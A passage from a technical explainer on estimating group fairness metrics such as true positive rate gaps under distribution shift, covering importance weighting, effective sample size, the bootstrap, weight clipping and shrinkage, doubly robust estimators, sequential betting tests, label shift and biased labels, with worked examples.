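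An estimate can be useful even when its variance is infinite. With a target variance of exactly 2, exp(L) is only 1.17, and *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that the average absolute error can be moderate even when the mean squared error is infinite. The estimate may therefore be reasonable even if its confidence interval is not. Real features such as age have limits, so the true variance in an audit is usually finite, but a sample of a few hundred may behave much as if the variance were infinite.

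### Every condition on a rate shrinks the sample

A group's TPR uses only that group's positives, so weighting reduces a sample that is already small. Suppose a test set has 10,000 labelled cases, group b makes up 5% of them, and 10% of the group are positives, which leaves 50 cases. If weighting reduces precision as much as in the urban–rural example, those 50 cases have an effective sample size of about 20. For a TPR of 0.8, the 95% interval is then about ±18 percentage points.

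Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem has a version for rare events that describes this compounding. In this version, the required sample size depends on the distance from the whole source population to the part of the target that matters, here the positives in group b. It equals the sample size needed within that subgroup divided by the subgroup's share of the source, so a subgroup that makes up 0.5% of the source requires a total sample 200 times larger than the one needed within it. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) builds on this theorem in search of a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

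The effective sample size has to be calculated within each group, because a figure for the whole test set can hide a large loss in one group. Pooling the qualified cases from both groups gives 1,100 cases with an effective sample size of 963, a loss of 12%, although group b alone has lost 61%. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference with time-to-event outcomes* (2026) similarly gives each treatment arm in a clinical study its own design effect, equal to 1 plus the variance of the weights in that arm.

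Even within a group, the effective sample size depends on the metric. In the variant of the example where only a quarter of rural people in group b are qualified, the group's 90 qualified people have an effective sample size of 32, and its 110 unqualified people have one of 48. The group's TPR is therefore less certain than its false positive rate, because it is based on fewer people and re-weighting reduces their effective number by a larger proportion.

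Medical researchers have long had the same difficulty with subgroups, even without weights. *Modern Causal Inference Approaches to Improve Power for Subgroup Analysis* (D'Alessandro, Kim and colleagues, 2025) discusses a trial of citalopram in 95 patients with a first episode of schizophrenia, 52 of whom completed it. The estimated effect on a depression scale was −0.75 (interval −2.55 to 1.05) for patients whose psychosis had gone untreated for less than 18 weeks, and 1.15 (interval −0.66 to 2.95) for the others. An auditor would want the difference between two such figures. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 1.9 has an interval of roughly −0.65 to 4.45, which is wider than either original interval. Borrowing patients from a second study would enlarge the sample, but 29 of that study's patients had less than a 5% chance of receiving the drug given their age, race and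 sex. Weighting by the inverse of such a chance gives a weight above 20.

### Noise makes absolute gaps look bigger

Auditors often report the absolute gap (its size without its sign), or the gap between the best and worst of several groups. Noise pushes both figures upwards on average. If the true gap is zero and its estimate has a standard error of s, positive and negative errors cancel in the average signed gap but not in the average absolute gap. For normally distributed errors, the absolute gap averages s × √(2/π), or about 0.8s.

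With the weighted standard error of 0.08, a perfectly fair model would show an average absolute gap of 0.06, and the gap would exceed 0.05 more than half the time. With the unweighted standard error of 0.038, the average would be 0.03. Weighting can therefore make a fair model look more unfair by adding noise. Noise inflates the average absolute gap less as the true gap grows. With the weighted standard error, the average is 0.076 for a true gap of 0.05 and 0.152 for a true gap of 0.15.

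Comparing more groups makes the problem worse. If ten groups all have the same true TPR and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates will average about 15 percentage points. Rafe and Das's comparison of the best and worst of 12 groups had this weakness.

The groups in a real audit also differ in size. If nine large groups have standard errors of 0.01 and a small one has 0.08, the small group will usually score best or worst, even when the model treats all ten identically. A rule that flags the worst-performing group, or that ranks models by their worst group, will then mostly pick out the group with the fewest effective cases. Neither the signed gap between two groups chosen in advance nor its interval has this bias.

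### Samples that look stable because they missed someone

The variance formula and the effective sample size use only the weights of people in the test set. If the most heavily weighted people are rare in the source, the test set may include none of them, and both figures will look misleadingly good.

Suppose one kind of person makes up 0.1% of a group's positives in the source and 20% in the target. Each person of this kind gets a weight of 200, and everyone else gets 0.8. A test set with 100 positives has a 90% chance of including nobody of the rare kind. All the weights are then equal, so the effective sample size is 100, but the estimate ignores a fifth of the target positives. If the test set includes one such person, the effective sample size drops to 2. That is much more accurate, because the average squared weight across the source is about 41, which makes 100 cases equivalent to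 about 2.5. Nine auditors in ten would therefore see no problem in the effective sample size, though they could notice that their weights average 0.8 instead of 1.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a related result about the estimated variance of weighted averages that divide by n. For any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it by some fixed sample size, no matter how different the two populations are. The sample size in the proof is astronomically large, so the theorem matters more as a principle than as a practical limit. In their more persuasive worked example, they re-weighted the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and estimated a quantity whose true value is 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small in samples of up to a million, understating the actual error. They could not prove the same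 result for estimates that divide by the sum of the weights, such as a weighted TPR, but suspect these may have a similar problem.

They suggest looking instead at the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and give 1% as an example threshold. In Owen's simulation of a software project's completion time, one of 10,000 simulated cases had 43% of the weight, and the effective sample size was 4.9. The largest share is easy to compute and worth reporting for each group, but a 1% threshold is too strict for small groups. With 100 cases or fewer, the largest share is at least 1% even if all the weights are equal. For group b's qualified cases, the largest share is 3.5%.

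This diagnostic also doesn't detect people who are missing from the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this with a counterexample in which a single value accounts for about half of the target but is extremely rare in the source. Until the sample includes that value, all the weights are equal and the largest share is tiny. No calculation based only on the sampled weights can solve this, so the auditor still has to check overlap against the target sample.

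### What the bootstrap captures

The variance formula treats the weights as known, but an auditor has usually estimated them. The bootstrap can include the error from estimating them. The auditor resamples each group's test cases and target sample with replacement, estimates the weights again, and recalculates the gap. The spread of the gaps over a thousand or so repetitions estimates the standard error. If the auditor keeps the original weights in every repetition, the bootstrap leaves out this error too.

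Ferreira (2026), in *weightflow*, describes survey software that repeats every weighting step for each bootstrap sample, including the adjustments for people who did not respond. Ferreira warns that treating the final weights as fixed understates the standard error. But estimating weights can also improve precision, because it corrects for a test set that happens to contain too many or too few of some kind of person. Ferreira makes a similar point about calibration, which adjusts weights to match known population totals.

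Both effects appear in the urban–rural example. With fixed weights, the standard error of group b's TPR is 0.079. If the auditor recalculates the urban and rural shares for each test set and knows the target's shares exactly, the standard error falls to 0.078. If the target's shares come from a sample of only 50 people, it rises to 0.081. These differences are tiny because the example has only two kinds of person. With dozens of features and a flexible classifier, re-estimating the weights could change the standard error much more.

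If the data are clustered, the auditor also has to resample whole clusters rather than individual records. For example, the auditor should resample patients if a hospital supplied several records for each one, or counties if a survey sampled whole counties.

The bootstrap can fail when cells are small. If a group has 100 test cases and only two are of a particular kind, about 13% of the bootstrap samples will include neither, and the weight for that kind will be undefined. Dropping those samples hides the instability that the auditor is trying to measure, so the report should include the number of failures alongside the interval.

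The bootstrap cannot draw anyone who is not in the original samples. In the example with the rare kind of person, if the test set missed them, all thousand repetitions would miss them too, and the auditor would get a narrow interval around the wrong number. The bootstrap is also unreliable when the weights have infinite variance, because a few extreme cases then determine the result of every repetition that includes them. It also doesn't account for a failure of the stable-label assumption, because every repetition uses the same labels from the same source.

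## What can be done about unstable weights, and what does each remedy cost?

In the urban–rural example, nearly all the uncertainty in the weighted gap comes from 20 heavily weighted rural people. An auditor can reduce the influence of such people or leave them out, but both steps move the estimate away from the figure the auditor wanted to measure. The alternatives require either a model that predicts the missing labels or new labelled cases.

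### Clipping the largest weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap. *Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) credits the method to Ionides (2008) and notes that it usually lowers variance but increases bias. With a cap of 2, the rural weight in group b falls from 3.5 to 2 and the urban weight stays at 0.375. The group's true positive rate (TPR) becomes (27 + 24) / (30 + 40) = 0.73, and the gap shrinks to 0.11.

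The table shows other caps. Total error is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, calculated with 0.15 as the true gap.

| Cap | Gap | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.068 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.053 | 0.104 |
| 0.375 (same as no weighting) | 0 | 0.038 | 0.155 |

A cap of 2 barely reduces the total error here, because it adds a bias of 4 points that nearly offsets the gain in precision. With four times as many cases in each group, the cap would raise the total error from 0.040 to 0.051, because more data reduces the random error but not the bias. For this reason, *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data* (2019) derives a cap that rises with the sample size.

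That paper uses "clipping" to mean a harsher rule, which sets any weight above the cap to zero. In the example, this would remove every rural member of group b and raise the group's TPR to 0.90, leaving a gap of 6 points in group b's favour. An auditor should check which rule their software applies.

The same cap can affect one group and not another. Group a's weights are all 1, so a cap of 2 changes only group b, whose mix differs most between the test set and the target. A cap's effect also depends on the scale of the weights. Weights of 3 and 28 give the same TPR as 0.375 and 3.5, but a cap of 2 would reduce both 3 and 28 to 2 and undo the correction entirely. The auditor should therefore scale each group's weights to average 1 before applying a cap. With more than two kinds of people, a capped estimate can fall outside the range between the raw and fully weighted figures.

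Clipping generally adds bias when the weights are correct, but it can reduce the bias that wrong weights cause. In *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011) simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 people and re-weighted the untreated people to resemble the treated ones. When they estimated the weights with a logistic regression that lacked the interactions and squared terms it needed, the estimated treatment effect was off by 30.3% on average. Clipping the weights at their 87th percentile cut this to 6.5%. Clipping did not help when they used boosted regression trees, which can learn such terms from the data. Setting the cap too low increased the bias for every method.

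Lee and colleagues conclude that analysts should improve the model that produces the weights before resorting to clipping. They also warn that an analyst could pick a cap to get a desired result. In the table above, an auditor who wanted a gap of 0.06 could get it by choosing a cap of 1, so the auditor should fix the cap before computing the gap.

Moderate weights do not guarantee a reliable estimate either. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) studied a similar problem, using a company's records from an old rule for allocating offers to estimate how well a new rule would do. Li designed the tests so that no weight could exceed 50, but the share of settings in which the weighted estimate failed still rose from 8% to 32% as the two rules' choices diverged.

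### Dropping people with poor overlap

Instead of capping large weights, an auditor can remove the kinds of people who cause them from both the test set and the target. A common rule in medical research drops anyone whose estimated probability of treatment is below 0.10 or above 0.90. *Bootstrap vs asymptotic variance estimation when using propensity score weighting* compares this rule with a threshold optimized for each dataset. The median optimized threshold was between 0.094 and 0.131 across the simulated scenarios, so the common rule is reasonable for comparing treatments.

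This rule works poorly in an audit because it uses the probability that a person comes from the target sample, which depends on the sizes of the two samples. Group b has 40 rural people in the test set. If the auditor collects 1,000 target members of group b, 700 of them are rural, so a rural person has a probability of 700/740 = 0.95 and the rule drops them. If the auditor collects only 200, 140 of them are rural, so the probability is 140/180 = 0.78 and the rule keeps them. The rural weight is 3.5 in both cases, so a limit on the weight would avoid this inconsistency.

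Whichever rule the auditor uses, the resulting estimate applies only to the people who remain. Without rural people, the model approves 90% of qualified applicants in both groups, so the gap is zero. This is correct and fairly precise for urban applicants, but it leaves out 70% of group b in the target, including everyone the model serves worst. Dropping rural people only from group b would be worse, because the audit would compare all of group a with just the urban part of group b.

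A restriction does less damage if it follows a boundary that matters in practice. To avoid poor overlap in their lung cancer analysis, Steingrimsson and colleagues limited the target population to people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for at least 30 years and either still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. American guidelines recommend screening nearly the same people, so the restricted population was close to the one for which doctors would use the model. A cut-off on an estimated probability rarely produces a recognisable population. The auditor should at least describe the excluded people and report what share of each group they made up. The audit can still include their selection rates, because calculating these doesn't require labels.

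### Shrinking the weights

Shrinkage moves all the weights part of the way towards 1. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, worked out how far to move them when someone trains a model on data with too few members of one group. They let λ be the share of influence that the minority group gets in training, and recommend

λ = (1 − γ) × (group's share of the target) + γ × (group's share of the training data)

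Setting γ = 0 gives full importance weighting, and γ = 1 gives no weighting. The best value is γ = b / (a + b), where a measures how much worse the model gets when trained on the wrong mix, and b is proportional to 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. The best γ is therefore closer to 1, meaning more shrinkage, when the minority group is small or when the groups are so alike that the mix hardly matters. The constants are unknown in practice, so γ is chosen by cross-validation.

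The tests used two standard datasets, Adult (predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, with women as the minority) and COMPAS (predicting reoffending, with Black defendants as the minority). The minority made up half of the target population in every test.

| Training data | No correction | Full weights | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 10% minority | 82.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| COMPAS, 10% minority | 65.2% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
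| Adult, 1% minority, 500 cases | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.3% |

The figures are accuracy in the target population. In the first two rows, shrinkage beats full weighting by less than the spread between repeated runs (0.5 points for Adult and 1 point for COMPAS). The last row shows more clearly why full weights can be harmful. The training data included only about five women, and accuracy with full weights varied by 2.2 points between runs, compared with 0.5 with shrinkage. In that row, making no correction did almost as well as shrinkage.

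Asiaee and Aryan also argue that the choice of baseline can distort estimates of how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy. When women made up 5% of 1,000 training cases, a model trained with such a constraint reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for an uncorrected model and 77.5% for a shrinkage-corrected one. The constraint therefore seemed to improve accuracy only because the uncorrected model had trained on the wrong mix of men and women. The argument is sound, but the example is weak support for it, because the uncorrected model reached 82.3% in another of their experiments on the same data, with 1,000 cases and only 1% women.

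None of this applies directly to the error rates of a fixed model, because Asiaee and Aryan assume that only the groups' proportions change. When everyone in a group has the same weight, shrinking that weight doesn't change the group's true positive rate (TPR).

An auditor could use the same idea and shrink the weights within a group, replacing w with (1 − γ)w + γ. With γ = 0.5, the weights in group b become 0.69 and 2.25 and the gap falls to 0.075. That gap is correct for a population made up half of the target and half of the source, rather than for the target alone. A smaller γ of about 0.15 would give the lowest total error in the example, but would only reduce it from 0.080 to 0.076. To find that γ, the auditor would need to know the bias that shrinkage introduces, which depends on the gap the auditor is trying to estimate.

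### Adding a model of the label

A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a label model, which predicts each person's chance of being a positive from their features and group. The label model fills in the missing labels in the target sample, and the weighted test cases correct its mistakes. Let m(x) be its prediction for a group member with features x, where x includes all the inputs of the audited model. Steingrimsson and colleagues write the TPR as a ratio whose two parts both have this form:

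numerator = target average of Ŷ × m(x) + test-set average of w × Ŷ × (Y − m(x))

denominator = target average of m(x) + test-set average of w × (Y − m(x))

These estimate the same two shares as the weighted TPR does. For the false positive rate, the auditor replaces Y with 1 − Y and m(x) with 1 − m(x). The weights must average 1 over the group's test cases, because a common factor in the weights no longer cancels.

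The urban–rural example shows why one correct component is enough. Location is the only variable, so the auditor directly models the share of group b that is qualified and the share that is both qualified and approved at each location. Half the members are qualified in each location. Among the 160 urban members, 72 (45%) are qualified and approved, as are 12 of the 40 rural members (30%). The target population is 30% urban and 70% rural, which gives a numerator of 34.5%, a denominator of 50% and a TPR of 0.69.

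Now suppose the label model ignores location and predicts the overall figure of 42% for everyone. Used alone, it would give a TPR of 0.84, the same as the raw test set. In the test cases, the true share is 3 points higher than predicted for urban people and 12 points lower for rural people. Weighting these errors to the target's mix gives an average of 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 12 = −7.5 points, and adding this to 42% gives 34.5% again.

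If instead the label model is right but the weights are wrong, the errors average zero at each location, so how the auditor weights them doesn't matter.

| TPR for group b | Correct weights | All weights equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label model uses location | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Label model ignores location | 0.69 | 0.84 |

In general, the bias of the numerator is the source average of

(weight used − true weight) × (true share − modelled share)

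The product is zero wherever either part is correct, and small where both are nearly correct. This also makes clipping safer. With a cap of 2, the TPR is still 0.69 when the label model uses location, but it is 0.76 when the label model ignores location, further from the truth than the 0.73 from clipping alone.

In *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) tested a doubly robust estimator on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each. They estimated a model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the outcomes. To make a model wrong, they left out squared terms that affected the outcome and the chance of being in the source. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true score.

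| Estimator | Models correct | Weight model wrong | Label model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 0.07% | −2.9% | – | – |
| Label model only | 0.08% | – | −9.4% | – |
| Doubly robust | 0.01% | 0.05% | −0.15% | −6.4% |

The unweighted score was 12% too low. The doubly robust estimator was almost unbiased whenever at least one model was correct. When both were wrong, its error was more than twice that of the wrong weights alone, so adding a poor label model to imperfect weights can increase the error. In practice, both models are usually somewhat wrong. When Morrison and colleagues used flexible models that learned the curves from the data, the error was −1.1%.

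Doubly robust estimates varied about 6% less than weighted ones when all the models were correct, but an auditor can't count on better precision. In the lung cancer analysis by Steingrimsson and colleagues, the standard error of the TPR was 0.029 with the doubly robust estimator and 0.024 with weights alone, probably because the doubly robust estimator averages directly over a target sample of only 219 people. In the urban–rural example, the standard error would hardly change, because the label model's figure for rural people comes from the same few rural test cases. A label model can add precision by using labelled cases from other groups, but this assumes that the groups are alike, which may be wrong.

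Having one correct model does not guarantee a valid confidence interval. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025), which develops doubly robust estimators for versions of demographic parity and equal opportunity, cautions that an estimate can converge to the right value without meeting the conditions for the usual interval. With flexible models, the product of the two models' errors must shrink faster than 1/√n. This holds if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), which many machine-learning methods achieve under suitable conditions. If one model stays wrong however much data there is, the other model's error must shrink faster than 1/√n. The auditor should also fit both models on different cases from those used to compute the estimate, so that overfitting doesn't hide the label model's errors.

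Doubly robust estimates are attractive mainly because they protect against badly estimated weights. When Li replaced the true probabilities behind the weights with estimated ones, the weighted estimates failed in 37% to 63% of settings, up from 6.3%, while the doubly robust estimates hardly changed. Under the worst model of the probabilities, the settings that looked safest by effective sample size tended to have the largest errors.

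Auditors of hospital or lending models often need to correct for both a different population and missing labels. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, derive a doubly robust estimator for this case, in which each labelled person's weight is the density ratio divided by their chance of having a label. They tested it on data from real patients in several American intensive care units, simulating the outcomes and making older patients less likely to have a label. Their estimator had the smallest bias in the three hospitals whose patients differed from the source, and correcting for only one of the two problems could leave a large error. But every method became biased when an unrecorded variable affected both the outcome and the chance of a label, or when the relation between features and outcomes changed in the target. The estimator's second model protects against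 mistakes in estimating the weights, but both models assume that labels are stable.

*Efficient Generalization and Transportation* (Zeng, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) covers the case where the target sample records fewer variables than the source. The paper is about treatment effects, but an auditor could use the same two steps. The first uses the full set of variables to account for who received a label. The second uses another regression to average the predictions over the variables the target sample lacks. The shared variables must still be enough to make outcomes comparable between the two populations.

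The audited model already predicts the label, but using it as the label model makes the audit circular. Suppose it gives 400 target members of group b a score of 0.8 and approves them, and gives another 600 a score of 0.2 and rejects them. If the scores are right, the group has 320 + 120 = 440 positives, of whom 320 are approved, so the TPR is 0.73. If the model underrates this group and 40% of the rejected people are really positive, there are 560 positives and the TPR is 0.57. The audit would miss this unfairness because it assumes that the scores are right for group b. The weighted test cases could correct the error only if the weights are right, so the label model no longer protects the audit against bad weights. The auditor should instead fit a separate label model to the labelled cases and let its predictions depend on group.

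### Sampling new cases with known probabilities

The weights are exact if the auditor decides each person's chance of getting a label. For example, a lender could approve a random 5% of the applicants it would normally reject, record whether they repay, and count each of them 20 times. Random selection within the target population guarantees overlap, and unrecorded information can't influence who is selected because no loan officer's judgement is involved. But some of those loans will default, and the results may take years.

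A small number of new labels can give a more precise estimate than a larger old test set. If the auditor drew 200 members of group b at random from the target, about 100 would be qualified, and the standard error of the group's TPR would be 0.046, compared with 0.079 for the existing 200 cases after weighting.

When labels arrive gradually, the auditor will want to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every batch would raise the chance of a false alarm. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with a sequential test, which an auditor can check at any time. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model is unfair. For equal opportunity, each round uses one new qualified person from each group, and the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

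1 + λ × (Ŷ for group a − Ŷ for group b)

The stake λ can change between rounds but may depend only on earlier results. With λ = 0.4, each round multiplies the wealth by 1.4 if the model approves only the person from group a, by 0.6 if it approves only the person from group b, and by 1 otherwise.

If the two TPRs are equal, no betting strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An auditor who declares the model unfair when the wealth reaches 20 has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, however often they check the results and whenever they stop. With TPRs of 0.84 and 0.69, a stake of 0.4 would make the wealth grow by about 3% a round and reach 20 after roughly 100 rounds. A real audit would take longer, because the gambler starts with a stake of zero and has to learn a good one.

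The test also works when some kinds of people are more likely to enter the sample than others, as long as the auditor knows the weights. The auditor multiplies each decision by its weight and divides every bet by twice the largest possible weight, so that the wealth cannot become negative. Smaller bets make the test slower. With group b's weights of 0.375 and 3.5, the auditor divides every bet by 7, and detecting the same gap would take about 400 rounds instead of 100. Chugg and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected number of rounds, and this bound grows roughly with the square of the largest weight. If one rare kind of person had a weight of 100, the auditor would have to shrink every bet, even if nobody of that kind ever entered the sample. Clipping the weights would allow larger bets, but the test's guarantee would no longer hold.

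The scale of the weights matters here too, because the test has no denominator to cancel a common factor. For equal opportunity, the weights must compare the qualified people in the target with the qualified people in the sample. Group b's usual weights do this only because half of its members are qualified in both the target and the sample. If the auditor must estimate the target's distribution, the guarantee still holds if they can bound the relative error, but wider bounds make the test slower.

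Chugg and colleagues tried the weighted version on health insurance data, sampling people from four regions in proportions that differed from the population's. Detecting unfairness took longer than with uniform sampling, but it was still faster than using permutation tests that were repeated on uniform samples and corrected for repeated testing.

Given enough data, the test will flag any difference, however small. An auditor can instead test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance, by splitting the starting wealth between two bets, one for each direction. The number of rounds then depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. With a true gap of 0.06 and a tolerance of 0.05, the leading term of the bound is 36 times as large as for a test against zero.

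## When does re-weighting make the answer worse?

Re-weighting can move an estimate further from the truth than the unweighted one when the assumptions behind the weights are false. Clipping, shrinkage and label models mainly make a weighted estimate more stable, and they do much less to correct this error. A larger test set reduces the estimate's variance but doesn't remove the bias.

### Label shift mistaken for covariate shift

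Suppose a model gives each applicant a high or a low score and approves the high scorers. In one group, 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people score high. Half the group is qualified in the test set, so half of it scores high. In the target population, only 20% of the group is qualified, but qualified and unqualified people score high at the same rates as in the test set. This is label shift, so the true positive rate (TPR) stays at 0.80.

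The auditor sees only that the share of high scorers has fallen from 50% to 32%, and assumes covariate shift. High scorers get a weight of 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64 and low scorers get 0.68 / 0.50 = 1.36. In the test set, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers are qualified, so the weighted TPR is

(0.32 × 0.8) / (0.32 × 0.8 + 0.68 × 0.2) = 0.65

If the other group also has a TPR of 0.80 and did not shift, the audit finds a 15-point gap that doesn't exist. A developer who lowered the first group's threshold to close it would create a real gap.

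| Figure for the shifted group | Test set | True value in the target | Covariate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The weights change the two rates that should stay the same. They also leave the positive predictive value (PPV) at 0.80, when it should be 0.50 because half of the people approved in the target are unqualified. Only the weighted selection rate is correct, so comparing it with the target's, which is usually a useful check, would not reveal these errors.

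The opposite mistake is just as serious. If the shift were covariate shift, the last column would be correct, and an auditor who assumed label shift would report a TPR of 0.80 and a PPV of 0.50. Both explanations fit the labelled test set and the unlabelled target sample perfectly, so more data of either kind would not show which is right. Label shift is testable in one respect, because it requires the target's features to be a mixture of those of qualified and unqualified people. Between 20% and 80% of the group should therefore score high. A share of 10% would rule out label shift, while covariate shift is compatible with any share.

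The auditor usually has to choose between assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift based on what is known about causes. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives weather forecasting as a case where label shift makes no sense, because today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's rain. Label shift is more plausible in diagnosis, but many models use both causes and effects of the label as inputs. A hospital model might include age, which affects the risk of disease, and temperature, which the disease affects, so neither assumption may hold exactly.

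### Which metrics survive label shift within groups

An auditor who is confident of label shift within groups can reuse the TPR and the false positive rate (FPR), but still needs to correct the PPV and overall accuracy. In a February 2026 paper, Asiaee and Aryan let prevalence change by a different amount in each group.

Predictive parity, like demographic parity, is provably preserved only under special combinations of shifts. The odds that an approved person is qualified equal the group's prevalence odds multiplied by TPR/FPR. Two groups' equal PPVs therefore stay equal only if their prevalence odds change by the same factor, for example if prevalence rises from 20% to 33% in one group and from 50% to 67% in the other.

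In simulations, Asiaee and Aryan varied prevalence between 10% and 70% in each of two groups. The equalized odds gap, which they define as the TPR gap plus the FPR gap, stayed near 0.03, while the selection-rate gap ranged from almost zero to more than 0.2. On the Adult income data, an unadjusted model had a selection-rate gap of 0.149 when the two groups' prevalences were 20% and 25%, and 0.216 when the prevalences were 8% and 45%.

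The shifts in the Adult data came from resampling people within each combination of group and label. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out that label shift always holds when data is re-weighted by class, because the mix within each class stays the same. The experiment therefore confirms the algebra, but it isn't evidence that real populations shift in this way.

To correct the PPV, the auditor needs the target prevalence, which can be estimated without target labels. One of the methods Asiaee and Aryan use is black-box shift estimation, which solves the formula for the selection rate backwards:

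prevalence = (target selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.20, which is correct. If the shift were covariate shift instead, the true prevalence would be 0.39, about twice the estimate. The method also becomes noisy when the model barely separates positives from negatives, because the denominator is close to zero.

### Weighting variables that are too coarse

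In the urban–rural example, the weighted TPR for group b uses the test result that the model approves 60% of qualified rural people. Suppose group b's rural test cases all came from a farming district with irregular incomes, but most of its rural members in the target commute to salaried jobs. The model approves 90% of the qualified commuters, so group b's true TPR in the target is 0.90.

| | Gap (group a minus group b) | Error |
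|---|---|---|
| True value in the target | −0.06 | |
| Raw test set | 0 | 0.06 |
| Weighted by location and group | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The weighted gap is three and a half times as far from the truth as the raw one, and it makes the model appear to disadvantage group b when the model slightly favours that group. The rural approval rate in the test set is 30 points lower than in the target population. Weighting raises the rural share of the group from 20% to 70%, so the error from that rate grows from 6 points to 21.

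Weighting generally relies more on the people who are scarcest in the test set, and they are often unusual in other ways too. Weighting by location improves on the raw gap here only if the model approves fewer than about 71% of group b's qualified rural people in the target population.

The auditor can catch this error by running the model on the target sample. If the model approves unqualified people at the earlier rates of 20% in urban areas and 10% in rural ones, the weighted test set gives an approval rate of 41% for group b, but the model actually approves about 52% of group b in the target. The check fails, however, if only 31% of the target's rural members are qualified, instead of half. The model then approves 35% of them, the same share as in the test set, so the selection rates match even though the true TPR is still 0.90.

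### A kind of person missing from the test set

Now suppose that group b's test cases include only the 80 qualified urban people and no rural people. Each of them gets the same weight, so the weighted TPR is the urban rate of 0.90. The true TPR in the original example is 0.69. The audit would show a gap of 6 points in group b's favour when the real gap is 15 points against it.

No diagnostic based on the normalised weights shows a problem, as in the earlier example of a rare kind of person missing from the test set. The effective sample size is 80 out of 80, yet the 95% interval, about 0.83 to 0.97, is far from the true value. The only warning is that the weights average 0.3 before normalisation instead of 1.

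*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026) warns that a large effective sample size can mislead in simulations too, and *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) gives the same warning about the sample variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that an estimate can be accurate only if the largest weight is a small share of the total, but their proof that a small share is enough covers only certain settings. An auditor can therefore use these diagnostics to reject an estimate but not to approve one.

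A table of locations within each group would show that rural cases are missing, but a missing combination is easier to overlook. Group b's test cases might include rural people and people over 65 but nobody who is both, and separate tables for age and location would not show the gap. The auditor could use a label model to estimate the missing outcomes, assuming that older rural people resemble others in the data, but nothing in the test set could confirm that assumption. Without such an assumption, the auditor can only put bounds on the rate.

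### Biased labels

All the estimators so far treat the recorded label as the true outcome. In criminal justice, the recorded label is usually an arrest, while the outcome of interest is an offence. Even if weighting corrects how often each kind of person appears in the data, offences that police never recorded are still missing from the labels.

Suppose a model flags people as likely to reoffend. In the target, half of one group lives in heavily policed areas and half in lightly policed ones, and people reoffend at the same rate in both. The model flags 70% of reoffenders in the heavily policed areas and 30% in the others, so the true TPR is 0.50. Police arrest 80% of reoffenders in the heavily policed areas but only 20% elsewhere, and the model flags arrested and unarrested reoffenders from the same area equally often. Even if the auditor weights the areas perfectly, the TPR based on arrests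 is

(0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.62

The raw TPR depends on where the test cases came from. If only 20% of them came from heavily policed areas, half of the arrested people would be from those areas, and the raw TPR would be 0.50. This is correct only because under-sampling heavily policed areas happens to cancel the under-recording of offences elsewhere. Weighting corrects the under-sampling but not the under-recording, so it raises the estimated TPR by 12 points. If police arrested the other group's reoffenders equally often everywhere, and its TPR were also 0.50, weighting would create a 12-point gap between two groups with the same true TPR.

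Arrest rates also differ between groups in reality, as they do in this example. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Similarly, in medicine, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) mentions underdiagnosis among people who receive substandard care or have trouble getting any. If a hospital misses a disease more often in one group, it records some sick members of that group as healthy.

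Fogliato and colleagues tested how much such errors could matter for COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants. Journalists at ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants low-risk more often. Critics replied that the imbalance followed from the groups' different rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues asked what would happen if the two groups actually reoffended equally often, which would mean 12% of all white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. They assumed that the records for Black defendants were accurate and that nobody was arrested for an offence they had not committed.

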